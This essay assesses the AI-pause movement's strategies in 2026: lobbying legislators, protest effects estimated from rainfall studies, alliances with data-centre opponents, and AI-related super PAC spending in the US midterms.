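Several experiments have tested whether hearing from constituents affects what legislators do. In New Hampshire, emails from constituents supporting smoke-free workplaces raised state legislators' support on critical votes by about 20 percentage points, according to Bergan, a political communication researcher who ran the study. In a later experiment in Michigan, Bergan and Rick Cole randomly chose which state legislators would get phone calls from constituents about a bill (Bergan 2015, *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*). They estimated that the calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill, as quoted in Washington Monthly.

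Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexico residents about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in the summer of 2008, then gave a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted. Nobody had lobbied them, so learning what voters thought seems to have been enough to change their votes.

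These effects are much larger than any that Camp and colleagues found when paid lobbyists approached state legislators. Unlike a lobbyist, a constituent can vote against the legislator at the next election. These results are fairly good evidence for PauseAI's basic idea.

Congress is harder to influence than a state legislature. A member of New Hampshire's lower house represents about 3,500 people and a member of Michigan's about 90,000, while a member of the US House represents about 760,000. *Writing Your Representatives*, which argues in favour of contacting lawmakers, accepts that members of Congress get more mail than state legislators, so each message probably counts for less. The bills in these experiments also dealt with familiar subjects. A state legislator could support a smoking ban at little political risk, but a member of Congress who backs a ban on superintelligence may face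 attack ads and an angry president.

Sending more messages may not solve this. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* argues that a large volume of letters used to show that voters cared, because letters took effort to organise. Now that 10,000 emails cost about as much to produce as 100, legislators have learned to discount them. In a survey of state legislators, the number of messages made no difference on prominent issues and counted against the sender on obscure ones. Legislators' trust in the source mattered more.

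Personal messages seem to do better. Public Citizen's *Personalized emails are key to boosting grassroots influence* cites a survey in which 88% of congressional staffers said such emails influenced the lawmakers they worked for. Staffers have a reason to say their bosses listen to voters, and Public Citizen is an advocacy group that wants people to write. Still, the two findings are consistent. Ninety-two people describing their own worries would probably help more than several hundred copies of a form letter, and PauseAI's slow method of coaching volunteers is better suited to producing personal messages than a large mailing list is.

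### Using rain to study protest

It is hard to measure what a protest achieves, because people protest most where the cause is already popular. If a county with a large rally later votes for the protesters' side, it might have done so anyway. Researchers can get around this problem by using differences in rainfall. Suppose two counties usually have the same chance of rain on a given date, but on the day of a national protest it rains in only one. Fewer people will turn out there, for reasons unrelated to politics, so researchers can compare what happens in the two counties afterwards. This is a natural experiment, a study that uses a chance event in place of random assignment.

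*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) applied the method to the Tea Party, a conservative movement whose rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009 drew between 440,000 and 810,000 people. Rain roughly halved attendance, keeping away about 0.082% of a county's population. In the 2010 elections to the House of Representatives, the share of the population voting Republican was 1.04 percentage points lower in counties where it had rained, and the Republican share of votes cast was 1.55 points lower. The number of Democratic votes barely changed, so the rallies seem to have worked mostly by getting more conservatives to vote.

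Dividing 1.04 by 0.082 gives between 12 and 13 Republican votes for every protester. One afternoon may have had such a large effect because the rallies also created organisations. Dry counties had about 13% more local organisers the following year, and roughly twice as many people at the 2010 rallies. Madestam and colleagues think people met at the first rally, formed groups and then persuaded their neighbours. House members from dry districts also cast about one more conservative vote out of the 24 that a conservative group scored in 2010.

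Rain is an imperfect substitute for random assignment because it falls on whole regions at once, and a wet region might be shifting towards the Democrats for some other reason. Researchers check for this with placebo tests, which repeat the calculation using rain on days without a protest. If rain on those days also seems to change the election, something other than the protest must be producing the result. Madestam and colleagues tried April dates from 1980 to 2008 and found none with a combined effect as large as that of the protest day. Rain on the protest day also did not predict the results of the 2008 election, which took place before the protest.

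### Earth Day, the Women's March and Black Lives Matter

Hungerman and Moorthy studied the effects of the first Earth Day, on 22 April 1970, by using differences in rainfall that day. Where it rained, people showed less support for environmental spending in surveys between 1977 and 1993, and babies born in the 1980s had more birth defects, which pollution can cause. Rain on the days before and after had no such effect. The finding on birth defects is statistically much stronger than the one on opinion, which is clear only among people who were under 20 at the time.

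Larreboure and González studied the Women's March of January 2017. Rain alone did not predict how many people marched, so they used a statistical procedure to pick a combination of weather measures that did. Places with larger marches then gave more votes to female candidates in the 2018 elections. Selecting the weather measures this way makes a chance finding more likely, so the result deserves less confidence than the Tea Party result.

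Klein Teeselink and Melios reported that the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests increased the Democratic vote that year, but their study fails its own placebo test. They repeated the analysis with rainfall from nine periods without the protests. If the method were sound, about one test in twenty would be significant by chance, but six of the nine were. The estimated effect of rain in a fortnight about a month before the protests was almost as large as that of rain during them. They suggest that the earlier rain may partly stand in for the later rain, because a wet spring often leads into a wet June. That could be true, but the test was meant to rule out other explanations for the result and did not.

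### A hundred protesters in one district

Michael Dickens combined the Tea Party and Women's March results and estimated that when an extra 1% of an area's population protests, the side they favour gains 11.95 percentage points of the vote. The standard error is 4.00, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 20 points. Few protests draw close to 1% of the population, and the Tea Party rallies drew about 0.16%. Dickens gave money to PauseAI US in 2024 and said he would prefer to find that protests work.

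If 100 people protest in a House district of 760,000, they make up about 0.013% of the population, and the estimate implies a gain of roughly 0.16 percentage points. If 300,000 people vote, that is about 470 votes, enough to decide only a very close race.

Even this small figure is probably too optimistic for AI. The estimate comes from two very large national movements, and it assumes that 100 protesters have a hundredth of the effect of 10,000. Counties that held a Tea Party rally had 815 protesters on average, and attendees knew that hundreds of other towns were holding rallies too. A hundred people protesting in only one district might get no news coverage and start no local group.

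Tea Party supporters could also vote Republican, and the Women's March could help female candidates. People worried about extinction can do little about it by voting if both candidates ignore the issue or both promise to deal with it.

The pooled estimate is also uncertain. When Dickens assumed that each published study was matched by an unpublished one that found no effect, the estimate fell to 6.43 and was no longer clearly different from zero. Separately, adding the flawed Black Lives Matter study lowered it to 7.89. Researchers have also mostly studied protests that became famous, so small movements that achieved nothing are missing from the evidence. Dickens is still about 90% confident that protests work in some circumstances, which seems reasonable for large peaceful ones. In its review, Social Change Lab expressed only low confidence that protests change policy.

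### The AI protests so far

In 2025 a PauseAI training conference that included a protest drew dozens of people. The marches of 2026 were larger, and their demands varied. In London on 28 February, people marched past the offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta to ask company heads to publicly support a pause, according to PauseAI (2026). Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) describes a March protest where marchers asked each company to stop development if all the leading ones did.

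Demonstrators returned to San Francisco in September, urging the mayor to declare a local AI emergency and asking company staff to resign (Africanews, *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears*, 2026). A nationwide protest in October was directed at Congress (KQED, *'Freeze AI Now'*, 2026). The next large marches were in London and ended near the prime minister's office. Marchers at the first, in November, carried placards describing AI as an extinction threat. Those at the second, in December, focused more on data centres and the power of technology companies (Anews, *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

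Attendance figures vary widely. PauseAI counted just over 300 marchers in February, while Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), written by one of its volunteers who took part, reported "thousands". For November, Mills (2026) gave a figure of around 1,000 in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, but Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) reported only hundreds. Torrez (2026) gave the year's lowest count in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*.

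| Date in 2026 | City | Main organisers | Reported attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | London | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug | Over 300 (PauseAI) or thousands (Extinction Rebellion UK) |
| March | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Nearly 200 (Tech Newsday) |
| 17 September | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | About two dozen (Torrez) or dozens (Africanews) |
| 21 November | London | PauseAI UK | Hundreds (Anews) or around 1,000 (Mills) |
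| 5 December | London | Pull the Plug, Extinction Rebellion | Hundreds (Anews) |

*One year of PauseAI UK* reports that attendance at the chapter's protests has doubled about every seven months. If 1,000 people really came in November, growth since February has been slightly faster. But even the lower estimate of attendance at the Tea Party rallies, scaled to Britain's population, is equivalent to about 100,000 marchers. If attendance at PauseAI UK's protests doubled every seven months from 1,000, it would reach that number in nearly four years, in the second half of 2030, well after the danger point that Coxon expects.

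PauseAI hopes that a crisis will suddenly bring in far more people than usual, and that trained organisers will be ready for them, because it does not expect steady growth to be enough. The Hugging Face attack was an early test of this, and the results were mixed. The San Francisco protest two months after OpenAI disclosed the attack drew far fewer people than the one in March, though holding it on a Thursday morning may have reduced turnout. The November march in London was probably PauseAI's largest up to then.

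### Violence and disruption

Violence looks likely to backfire, though a small movement that is running out of time may be tempted by the attention it attracts. Wasow used rainfall to study violent protests in the United States in the 1960s and estimated that they reduced the Democratic share of the white vote by about 5.6 percentage points. The margin of error is wide, from under 1 point to more than 10, but the effect is opposite to that of the peaceful protests.

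An AI movement with about a thousand marchers would be especially vulnerable, because one attack could become the only thing most people knew about it. PauseAI requires its members to be nonviolent and says it will publicly break with anyone who advocates violence.

Nonviolent disruption is harder to judge. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil repeatedly blocked the motorway around London. Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed the same people before and after that week of protest. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group that had not taken part. Researchers call this a radical flank effect. The survey had no comparison group, and people who followed the protests closely may have been growing more supportive of climate campaigns anyway.

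If the same thing happened with AI, a blockade of a company's offices would mostly help groups that took no part in it. PauseAI would like to be one of those groups. It keeps its protests lawful and conventional, and uses them to show politicians how many voters are worried. But Friends of the Earth was already well known in Britain when Just Stop Oil blocked the motorway. Few people have heard of PauseAI or ControlAI, so people annoyed by a blockade might not know a moderate alternative existed.

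## Alliances with groups that oppose AI for other reasons

A campaign against superintelligence could grow much faster by joining people who already oppose AI for other reasons. Over one weekend in July 2026, protesters held 142 demonstrations against AI data centres in 42 states, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). By comparison, PauseAI UK's biggest march of the year drew around 1,000 people at most. But most people who fight data centres want lower electricity bills or a quieter town, and a campaign that joins them could end up working mainly for those goals.

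Extinction campaigners have few supporters of their own to bring to an alliance. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe the campaigners' field as an elite-led project that treated AI as a technical problem. Climate and animal welfare campaigners, by contrast, presented their causes as social problems from early on.

### What the possible allies want

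In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute brought about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans, including union representatives, religious leaders, progressive organisers and conservative commentators. It deliberately left out the AI industry. The attendees did not know who else was coming until they arrived, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*.

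The meeting led to the Pro-Human AI Declaration in March. Its demands include labels on AI-generated content, a ban on legal personhood for AI systems, and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders all signed. Max Tegmark, the institute's founder and chair, promoted the declaration by saying that superintelligence could "replace every human job". That is a good argument to put to a union, but it is about job loss rather than extinction.

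Other allies worry about products already on sale. Parents whose children died by suicide after talking to chatbots came to the institute's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington in September, according to NHPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) reported that populist conservatives distrust the technology companies Trump has sided with and fear these companies could damage the American economy.

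Sanders and Bannon both attacked "oligarchs" at the assembly, but they disagreed about China. Sanders urged Trump to agree with Chinese President Xi Jinping to slow AI down, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from every part of the AI industry. The New Republic's *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* described an awkward silence. An international ban would need China's agreement, so this disagreement could matter more than what they have in common.

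The left is divided too. In Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), Leigh Phillips writes that many on the left dismiss extinction warnings as hype that helps technology companies by exaggerating their products' power. Phillips thinks the danger is real. He also warns against treating blue-collar workers, presumably those who build data centres, as class traitors. It would be hard to maintain an alliance that included both construction workers and the people trying to stop their projects.

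### The votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, communities in ten states voted on whether to restrict data centres. Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping* counted 43 wins for restrictions out of 44 votes, National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counted 40 out of 41, and Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* counted 44 out of 45. By any of these counts, the industry won only once, in Harwood, North Dakota, which has about 800 people. Many of the other places were also villages or small towns.

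Campaigns against data centres have the local organisation that campaigners on extinction risk lack. Shortly before the deadline to get a measure on the ballot, residents of Upper Sandusky, Ohio, learned they were 20 signatures short of the 212 they needed. They collected more, reaching 229, and won more than 76% of the vote. Nationally, the industry and its allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to an activist group quoted in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026).

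They also have support in both parties. Lawyers at the group Conserve Ohio drafted the Upper Sandusky measure. Nick Owens, who co-founded the group after a developer bought farmland near his home, was a Trump delegate at the 2024 Republican convention, according to The Post Millennial's *Voters deliver backlash against data centers, AI*. A safety bill will need votes from at least four Republican senators, and those senators' own voters may be more able to persuade them than anyone from an AI safety group.

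The votes are weak evidence of concern about extinction, though. Campaigners talked mostly about utility bills, noise and the environment, as the Center for AI Safety acknowledges. It cites a poll in which 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress, but that wording does not separate fear of AI from anger about data centers. Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* reports that in September, after Coxon's resignation, the pollster David Shor ranked AI 22nd out of 39 issues by importance to voters.

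### Whether blocking data centres slows AI

Developers make models more capable partly by training them with more computing power, so a shortage of data centres could slow developers down. Local opponents have stopped a lot of projects. Data Center Watch, run by the AI security company 10a Labs, counts projects that opposition has blocked or delayed, and its *Q1 2026* put the total for that quarter at about $130 billion. The news site Heatmap counts only cancellations, and found about $130 billion of them in the third quarter, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gave half that amount for the same quarter.

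| Quarter of 2026 | Value of projects | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | About $130 billion | Blocked or delayed | Data Center Watch |
| Second | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed | Tom's Hardware |
| Third | About $130 billion | Cancelled | Random Lengths News |
| Third | $64 billion | Halted | McLaren |

Heatmap's total for the first nine months was at least $260 billion. Comparing this with the $800 billion or more that the largest technology companies expected to spend on data centres and AI during 2026 makes it seem larger than it is, because a project's price covers several years of work and many projects fail early, before the developer has spent much. More construction also gives people more projects to oppose, as the researcher who wrote an earlier Data Center Watch study acknowledged in Mother Jones' *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data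 centers* (2025).

These figures don't measure how much computing power the companies lost, because a developer that cancels a project in one county may build it in another. The Center for AI Safety expects developers to relocate this way and thinks a nationwide ban would send construction abroad, but it offers no measurements. In August 2025, the city council in Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a $3.6 billion Amazon project. Three months later, Jordan and Stoll (2025) wrote in *Local Governments are Learning How to Negotiate With Data Center Developers* that the project might still go ahead.

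Developers find it harder to move their data centres elsewhere as more places refuse them. By October 2026, moratoriums in Texas and New York were holding up projects, and statewide moratoriums are much harder to avoid than a village's. National Law Review reports early signs that sites with permission and power are becoming more valuable, which suggests that developers expect a shortage. Yet many of the November measures were modest. Some apply only to data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and others last only 180 days. One of the strictest, in Kansas, bans the data centres that use the most water for ten years, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

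Timing is a bigger problem for anyone who expects superintelligence soon. Voters in Sunbury, Ohio, blocked a $2 billion Amazon data centre, but Amazon had not planned to start building it until 2028. If Coxon is right that the danger will come in 2027 or 2028, the data centre would have opened too late to contribute to it. State law often protects projects that already have approval, so new restrictions mostly affect later ones. Developers can also find more efficient methods that improve their models without more computing power. A company that did run short of computing power could limit its customers' use before it cut back on research.

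Local restrictions therefore probably do very little to lower extinction risk before 2028. They could matter more if progress takes longer than Coxon expects, or if Congress passes the national moratorium that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want.

### An environmental group campaigns for the ban

Opponents of data centres can also help by campaigning against superintelligence directly. Food & Water Watch, an environmental nonprofit, has asked supporters to write to Congress in favour of Sanders and Casar's bill. The sample letter in its *Ban Artificial Superintelligence* begins with Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI destroys humanity. It then accuses AI executives of "ruining communities and our environment with dirty AI data centers", and ends with a fairly detailed account of the ban and the pause.

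This alliance is close to ideal for campaigners against extinction risk. A group that recruited its members to protect food, water and the climate is asking them to support the exact measure the campaigners want. The campaigners did not have to weaken it or add anything about electricity bills.

But the ban is not the group's main cause. After the midterms, Mitch Jones of its sister organisation, Food & Water Action, told Democrats in Congress to first reject a bill on building permits and then pass a moratorium on new data centres.

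The alliance could also make the ban look like a Democratic project. Food & Water Action's *Elections Across U.S. Are Clear Rebuke of Unchecked AI Data Center Buildout* (2026) presented the election results as a defeat for Trump's "Big Tech, Big Oil, Pro-Polluter Agenda". A second version of the petition, Food & Water Watch's *Congress*, ran on a page belonging to the liberal website Daily Kos. Such appeals may attract thousands of Democrats but put off people like Owens.

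### ControlAI's case for a single issue

ControlAI once campaigned against deepfakes, but since the end of 2024 it has worked only on extinction risk. It expects voters who fear for their lives to refuse a half-measure that voters with a vague dislike of AI would accept.

In September 2026, while AI insiders were warning of extinction, the House was preparing to vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill to protect households from higher energy costs caused by data centres. Lower energy costs would satisfy many opponents of data centres but do nothing about superintelligence. The Speaker, Mike Johnson, rejected a moratorium on AI because he thought China would overtake the United States. He would probably have opposed one even without the energy bill, so the bill may not have replaced anything stronger.

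The origin of the American ban bill also supports ControlAI's view. Mowshowitz reports that reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book solely about extinction, convinced Casar of the danger.

ControlAI's main historical example is environmentalism. The group thinks the movement welcomed anyone sympathetic to the environment, became entangled with anti-capitalist groups, and so came to oppose nuclear power, carbon capture and market-based policies that would have reduced emissions. Germany fits this account fairly well. After decades of anti-nuclear campaigning, it closed its last nuclear plants in 2023 while still burning coal.

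But environmentalists have won specific measures with very broad support. The broad coalition behind Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign got the British climate law it wanted. Governments also agreed in 1987 to phase out the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Cutting carbon emissions has been much harder, but a narrower movement would also have faced a world economy powered mostly by fossil fuels, in which every country had a reason to let others go first. The Big Ask suggests that a campaign can accept almost any ally as long as all its allies ask for the same thing.

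### Whether stronger groups could take over

Some critics of PauseAI fear that politically inexperienced organisers could win wide public support for government control of AI, which more skilled politicians and lobbyists would then use for their own ends. For example, AI companies might set up a joint body to regulate themselves and get it a seat on the panel that decides which research may continue. The panel would stop their competitors, while the companies kept working towards superintelligence under an exemption for safety research. The critics think this would be worse than a half-measure, because the public would believe the problem was solved and the companies would be harder to control than before.

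The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* accuses Amodei and Altman of planning something similar. It argues that their proposals for slower development would create a cartel, because smaller companies could not afford to comply. The article is partisan and offers little evidence about their motives. But Anthropic sent Congress a weak draft law in October, when public alarm might have helped a stronger one.

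The critics cite the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to restrain the railroads, and say the railroads ended up using it to suppress competition. Historians disagree about this. Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that railroad managers had wanted federal regulation because they could not stop undercutting one another. But the 1887 law banned the pools in which railroads shared traffic or revenue, and Albro Martin argued in *Enterprise Denied* (1971) that the commission later held rates so low that railroads could not invest enough.

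Events in 1935 are better evidence for the critics' view. Congress, with the railroads' support, gave the commission power over interstate trucking, and the commission then made it hard for new trucking firms to compete. This happened 48 years after the commission was created, so it is a better warning about what happens to regulators over time than about a sudden takeover of a protest movement. AI companies could move much faster, since they are already helping to write the rules.

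PauseAI accepts that it could be taken over and says it is organising to prevent this. It wants a demand so clear that supporters would notice if anyone changed it, local organisers who understand the reasons for it, and no ties to any political party. For example, one of its Australian directors says a volunteer suggested ethical investment guidelines that would consider how much a company adds to catastrophic risk. Within minutes, a representative from another country who had worked on climate campaigns pointed out how companies might exploit the guidelines, as they had with greenwashing.

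That is encouraging, but correcting a volunteer is much easier than resisting a senator or a large union. PauseAI's stronger argument is that public anger about AI will grow whatever PauseAI does. If extinction campaigners stay away, people with less reason to ask for a pause will organise that anger instead.

The new Congress will test both views from January 2027. Food & Water Action named nine House candidates who had campaigned for a national moratorium on data centres and had won or were likely to win. It will be good evidence for broad alliances if most of them also sponsor a ban on superintelligence. If they settle for cheaper electricity and lose interest in the rest, ControlAI will have been right. The fear of a takeover would look justified if Congress passed a law exempting the largest companies' own research and the movement's supporters celebrated it.

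## Spending on elections

Campaigners also tried to influence who was elected to Congress in the 2026 midterms. One network of super PACs backed candidates who wanted stricter AI rules, and another backed candidates who wanted lighter ones. Together, the two networks spent well over $100 million, more than twice what ControlAI is seeking to fund a year's work.

### What election money can buy

Election spending can win a seat for a candidate who would otherwise lose. A candidate who is sure to win may still be grateful for a donation, or at least be willing to talk to the donor. Spending to defeat one politician can also make others afraid of being targeted next. This may be the best value for money, because one well-publicised defeat can influence hundreds of other lawmakers.

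In 2024 the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent more than $40 million against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, who lost. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* describes this as a warning to other politicians not to cross the industry. Such attacks can work even if voters don't care about the issue. An earlier crypto super PAC used whatever criticism would hurt most and never mentioned crypto, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*. But the damage may not last. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that Brown won a Senate seat again in 2026, partly by campaigning on voters' unease about data centres.

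### The two networks

Leading the Future started in August 2025. It wants a single set of federal rules to replace state laws, and opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million.

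Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First a few months later to oppose it. Their network combines a 501(c)(4), Public First Action, with super PACs for each party. It campaigns for safety standards, transparency and whistleblower protections.

Anthropic (2026) has given Public First Action $40 million on the condition that the group not use any of it to influence a candidate's election. Many news outlets had assumed that the first $20 million would pay for campaign advertisements. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed the restriction and suggested that this mistake had helped Public First by making it look richer than it was.

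The restricted money can still support election work indirectly. Under the usual reading of the tax rules, a 501(c)(4) must keep election work below half of its spending. So for each dollar of Anthropic's money that Public First Action spends on public education, it can spend up to about a dollar from other donors on candidates. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC, which can spend it on elections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

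A third group, the Guardrails Alliance, started in June 2026 to counter Leading the Future and similar groups. It spent more than $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez of California and the Republican candidate Aaron Flint in Montana, who both lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
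| Aim | Stricter AI rules | Light federal rules in place of state laws |
| Best-known donors | Anthropic (not for elections), Dario Amodei | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans |
| Spending on the midterms | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Backed candidates who won seats in Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48 |

The spending and results in the table come from NDTV Profit, which counted them when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

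### Why the win rates mislead

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of the time and Public First's 59%, but Leading the Future put much of its money into safe seats, so its higher win rate doesn't show that it had more influence. A donor who supports 100 candidates with a 98% chance each can expect 98 winners without changing any result. If another donor supports ten candidates with a 30% chance each and five win, the win rate is only 50%, but the donor may have gained two seats, because only three wins were expected.

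*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) uses federal records to calculate that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

A group that wants access has reason to support candidates who are likely to win, but those candidates may not agree with it. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and supported state AI rules that the group's donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" and said AI "could also destroy our kids".

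### The Bores primary

The networks spent about 42% of their primary-election money on one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member and the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act. He ran for Congress in a Manhattan district where the winner of the Democratic primary would almost certainly take the seat. His programme included independent testing of frontier models and a possible kill switch.

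Leading the Future made him its first target in November 2025. It spent about $8 million against him, partly on ads that attacked his past work for the data company Palantir rather than his views on AI. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and two smaller groups added nearly $6 million.

Bores's main opponent, Micah Lasher, had the support of the governor, the retiring congressman and former mayor Michael Bloomberg, who backed him with at least $10 million. Counting that money, outside groups and donors spent about $21 million for Bores and $18 million against him or for Lasher, so Bores had only a small financial advantage. Bores lost on June 23, 2026, by 39% to 35%.

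Bores was never the favourite. Bettors on the prediction market Kalshi gave him a 10% chance when the attacks began and 31% on the day before the vote. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought the attacks had helped Bores by making him the AI industry's chief enemy. The attacks brought him national attention and probably much of his funding, so it is hard to say whether they cost him votes overall.

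### Who gained

Leading the Future kept an expert on AI law out of Congress. However, Public First Action raised $20 million in ten days around the primary, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and its organisers attributed the donations to a backlash against the industry's spending.

The campaign also caused trouble inside OpenAI. At a tense meeting in May, employees pressed Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, to explain the company's links to Leading the Future, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. OpenAI said in a statement on June 1 that it did not direct the group and that no outside political group represented its views. Congressional staff may not have believed this. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, said they routinely described the group's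 positions as what "OpenAI wants".

In September the Brockmans backed out of a planned second donation of $25 million. Greg Brockman called the super PAC a "distraction" at OpenAI, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026). In *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, Lovely (2026) used internal messages to describe how staff pressure led to that decision. The primary was probably not the only reason, because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack in the meantime. Ron Conway, an investor and the only named Democratic donor to Leading the Future, also said he would give no more.

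Leading the Future doesn't seem to have scared other candidates, if that was its aim. Dozens of Democrats won in November after campaigning against the technology industry. Even Lasher used his victory speech to tell "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either. Leading the Future also endorsed the RAISE Act, despite having spent millions to defeat the act's sponsor. The endorsement may have been a real concession, or an attempt to keep national rules from going further than a fairly mild law.

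Safety campaigners also lost the chance to have Bores start work on a frontier safety bill in January, with his unusual knowledge of the subject. Lasher supports a national moratorium on building data centres, but AI was less central to his campaign than to Bores's.

### What experiments on persuasion have found

Kalla and Broockman, who ran the CREDO Action experiment on access to Congress, also studied whether campaigns change votes. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017) combines 40 existing field experiments with nine of their own. In a typical experiment, a real campaign mails, phones or visits a randomly chosen group of voters and leaves a similar group alone. Researchers then compare how the two groups vote.

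| Contest | When the campaign contacted voters | Average effect, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| General election | Last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election | Earlier, with the effect measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election | Earlier, with the effect measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary | Any time | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
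| Ballot measure | Any time | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

These figures cover the earlier experiments. The nine new ones tested doorstep conversations, which ought to be among the most persuasive methods, and also found an average effect of zero in general elections.

Kalla and Broockman think party labels explain the difference between general elections and primaries. By November most voters know which party they prefer, and one more leaflet does not change that. In a primary all the candidates belong to the same party, so voters have to rely on other information. An effect of 0.13 points would give a House candidate about 390 extra votes if a campaign contacted all 300,000 voters in a district.

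The average effect of 4.51 points in primaries is poorly supported. It rests on seven estimates, and the three largest come from one study, including a gain of 42 points when the candidate visited voters in person, which a super PAC cannot arrange. The most precise estimate, from a mail campaign, was 1.4 points. If the attacks moved 1.4% of voters from Bores to Lasher, Bores would still have lost by about one point without them, whereas a shift of 4.5% would have decided the race.

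Most of the experiments tested mail, phone calls and visits, while super PACs spend heavily on television and online advertising. Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that these ads also have zero effect in general elections, though they have less evidence for this. They did not study what happens when a candidate changes position or attracts different news coverage, which may have affected Bores's campaign more than the ads did.

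Even so, primaries look like the better place to spend. Leading the Future reached the same conclusion and spent $27.4 million on them. Public First's clearest success may have been in North Carolina in March, where it spent more than $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee. She narrowly defeated a challenger. Foushee co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI and has promised to demand federal transparency and technical standards.

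### Wiener, Rutinel and Graham

Two authors of state AI laws won House seats in November with Public First's help. Scott Wiener wrote California's SB 53, and Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting him. Manny Rutinel helped write Colorado's AI law and made it central to his campaign. Both have experience passing AI laws despite industry opposition, although Colorado's law mainly addressed discrimination by AI systems, not loss of control.

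Leading the Future's most expensive effort in a competitive race failed. Its Republican arm (American Mission) and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, a state Trump won by 18 points in 2024. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and promised more protection for children online. Graham lost with 46.5% of the vote, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

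Carson called the election results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But Democrats won almost everywhere that year, including places where AI was not the main issue. Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races.

In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either Public First or Leading the Future lost, according to a *Fortune* tally that Stan cites. If support for AI safety had won many votes by itself, the Republicans Public First backed should have done noticeably better than those Leading the Future backed. Party seems to have mattered much more than AI policy. A better test would compare each candidate's result with those of similar candidates in similar districts.

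### What the exit polls asked

In NBC's exit poll, two thirds of voters said they expected AI to do society more harm than good. The question covered harm of any kind, so a voter worried about jobs or chatbots could have given the same answer as one worried about extinction from superintelligence.

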